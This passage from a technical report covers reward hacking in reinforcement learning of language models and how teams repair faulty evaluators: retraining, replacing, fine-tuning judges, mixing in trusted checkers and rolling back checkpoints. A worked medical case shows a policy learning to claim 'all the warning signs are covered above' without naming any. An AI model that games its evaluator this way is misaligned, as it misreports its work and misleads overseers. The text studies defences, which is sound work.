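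The benefit of replacing the evaluator depends on how often the old one fails on the responses in the run. On 168 answers in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the correct verdict 95.24% of the time and Math-Verify 5.95%. The test exaggerates the difference because it included only answers on which Math-Verify had disagreed with another strong judge. In the paper's training runs of Qwen3-4B-Base with different checkers, a strong checker mattered most on data whose answers were hard to verify. These experiments compare evaluators used from the start, so they don't show how much replacing one midway through a run would repair.

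Retraining the evaluator on current rollouts can restore lost accuracy, as Singh and colleagues found with their fine-tuned judges. After a rollback, the evaluator also has to score older kinds of response again. Singh and colleagues' results are reassuring here, since judges trained on newer models' responses were between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better at judging older responses than judges trained on older models' responses.

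Keeping the old training data helps too. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, although each retraining then takes more compute than the last. Rewards from before and after retraining also aren't on the same scale, as with any other change of evaluator.

The strongest evidence from actual training runs concerns one judge that gave credit to empty or meaningless answers. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning it on known tricks cut its wrong credits from an average of 655 per run to 42 over ten runs. The fine-tuning also prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it on two datasets. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a repaired evaluator still needs monitoring.

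### Mixing in a trusted evaluator

A team can also keep the faulty evaluator and let a trusted one supply the rewards on some steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on every tenth step meant a run that would have plateaued was only delayed, but they needed it on every second step to prevent a collapse.

In most cases the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then credited nearly every answer, so the steps that used it gave the policy almost no training signal. Only the steps with the perfect checker still pushed the policy towards correct answers. If a team stopped using the trusted evaluator, the policy would still produce the feature and could earn undeserved credit for it.

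In a run like Liu and colleagues', scoring every tenth step with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $10,000 for the input, and scoring every second step would cost about $49,000. Egashira and colleagues also had a checker that was never wrong, which nobody has for medical advice, and they alternated during training instead of waiting until a habit had spread. Their results therefore support the method more for preventing such habits than for removing them.

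### How far researchers have tested these repairs

Only seven of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

| Repair | Policies trained in the tests | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting with a retrained evaluator | One, by Wolf and colleagues | Larger policies |
| Rolling back to a checkpoint within a run | None in these studies | Any direct test |
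| Correcting for error rates | Five, by El Mansouri and colleagues, but only two with real reward models | Exploitable errors |
| Replacing the evaluator | One in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* | Switching during a run |
| Fine-tuning a judge on known tricks | One, with one judge | New tricks |
| Alternating with a trusted evaluator | One or two small models, on sums | Habits that have already spread |

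### One case from alarm to decision

Suppose a medical run follows the monitoring plan described earlier, with about 300 unmet criteria per check. Up to step 500, the evaluator wrongly credits about 15 of them, or 5%. At steps 525, 550 and 575, it wrongly credits 24, 26 and 28. The CUSUM chart rises from zero to 1.7, 4.9 and then 9.6, passing its threshold of 9 at step 575.

The panel scores a new sample from step 575, and the false-positive rate is again about 9%. Experts agree with nearly all of the panel's rejections. The anchors' scores haven't changed, so the cause is response shift. The experts notice that many of the wrongly credited answers end with "all the warning signs are covered above" even though the answers name none.

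The policy was already learning the habit by step 500, although the chart shows a change only after that. A text search of the stored rollouts finds the sentence in 1% of responses at step 450, 12% at step 500 and 45% at step 575. The panel then scores the checkpoints from steps 450 and 575 on the same held-out prompts, and their averages are 0.61 and 0.60. Over the same period, the training reward rose from 0.70 to 0.75.

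The team adds a rule to the grading prompt that claiming to cover something doesn't count as covering it, then retests the whole rubric. The evaluator now rejects 48 of 50 bad answers that contain the sentence. Correcting for the average error rates would not have produced this improvement.

The team rolls back from step 575 to step 450. Repeating the 125 steps takes 12.5 hours at the speed of Liu and colleagues' run, and the panel found no progress that would be lost. Continuing from step 575 would save that time, but nearly half of the responses already contain the sentence, and Wolf and colleagues' policies recovered badly from such a start. Restarting the whole run would take 45 hours more than rolling back, and nothing suggests that the step 450 checkpoint is unsound. At every later check, the team searches the new rollouts for the sentence and reworded versions of it. If either becomes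 more common, the repair hasn't worked.
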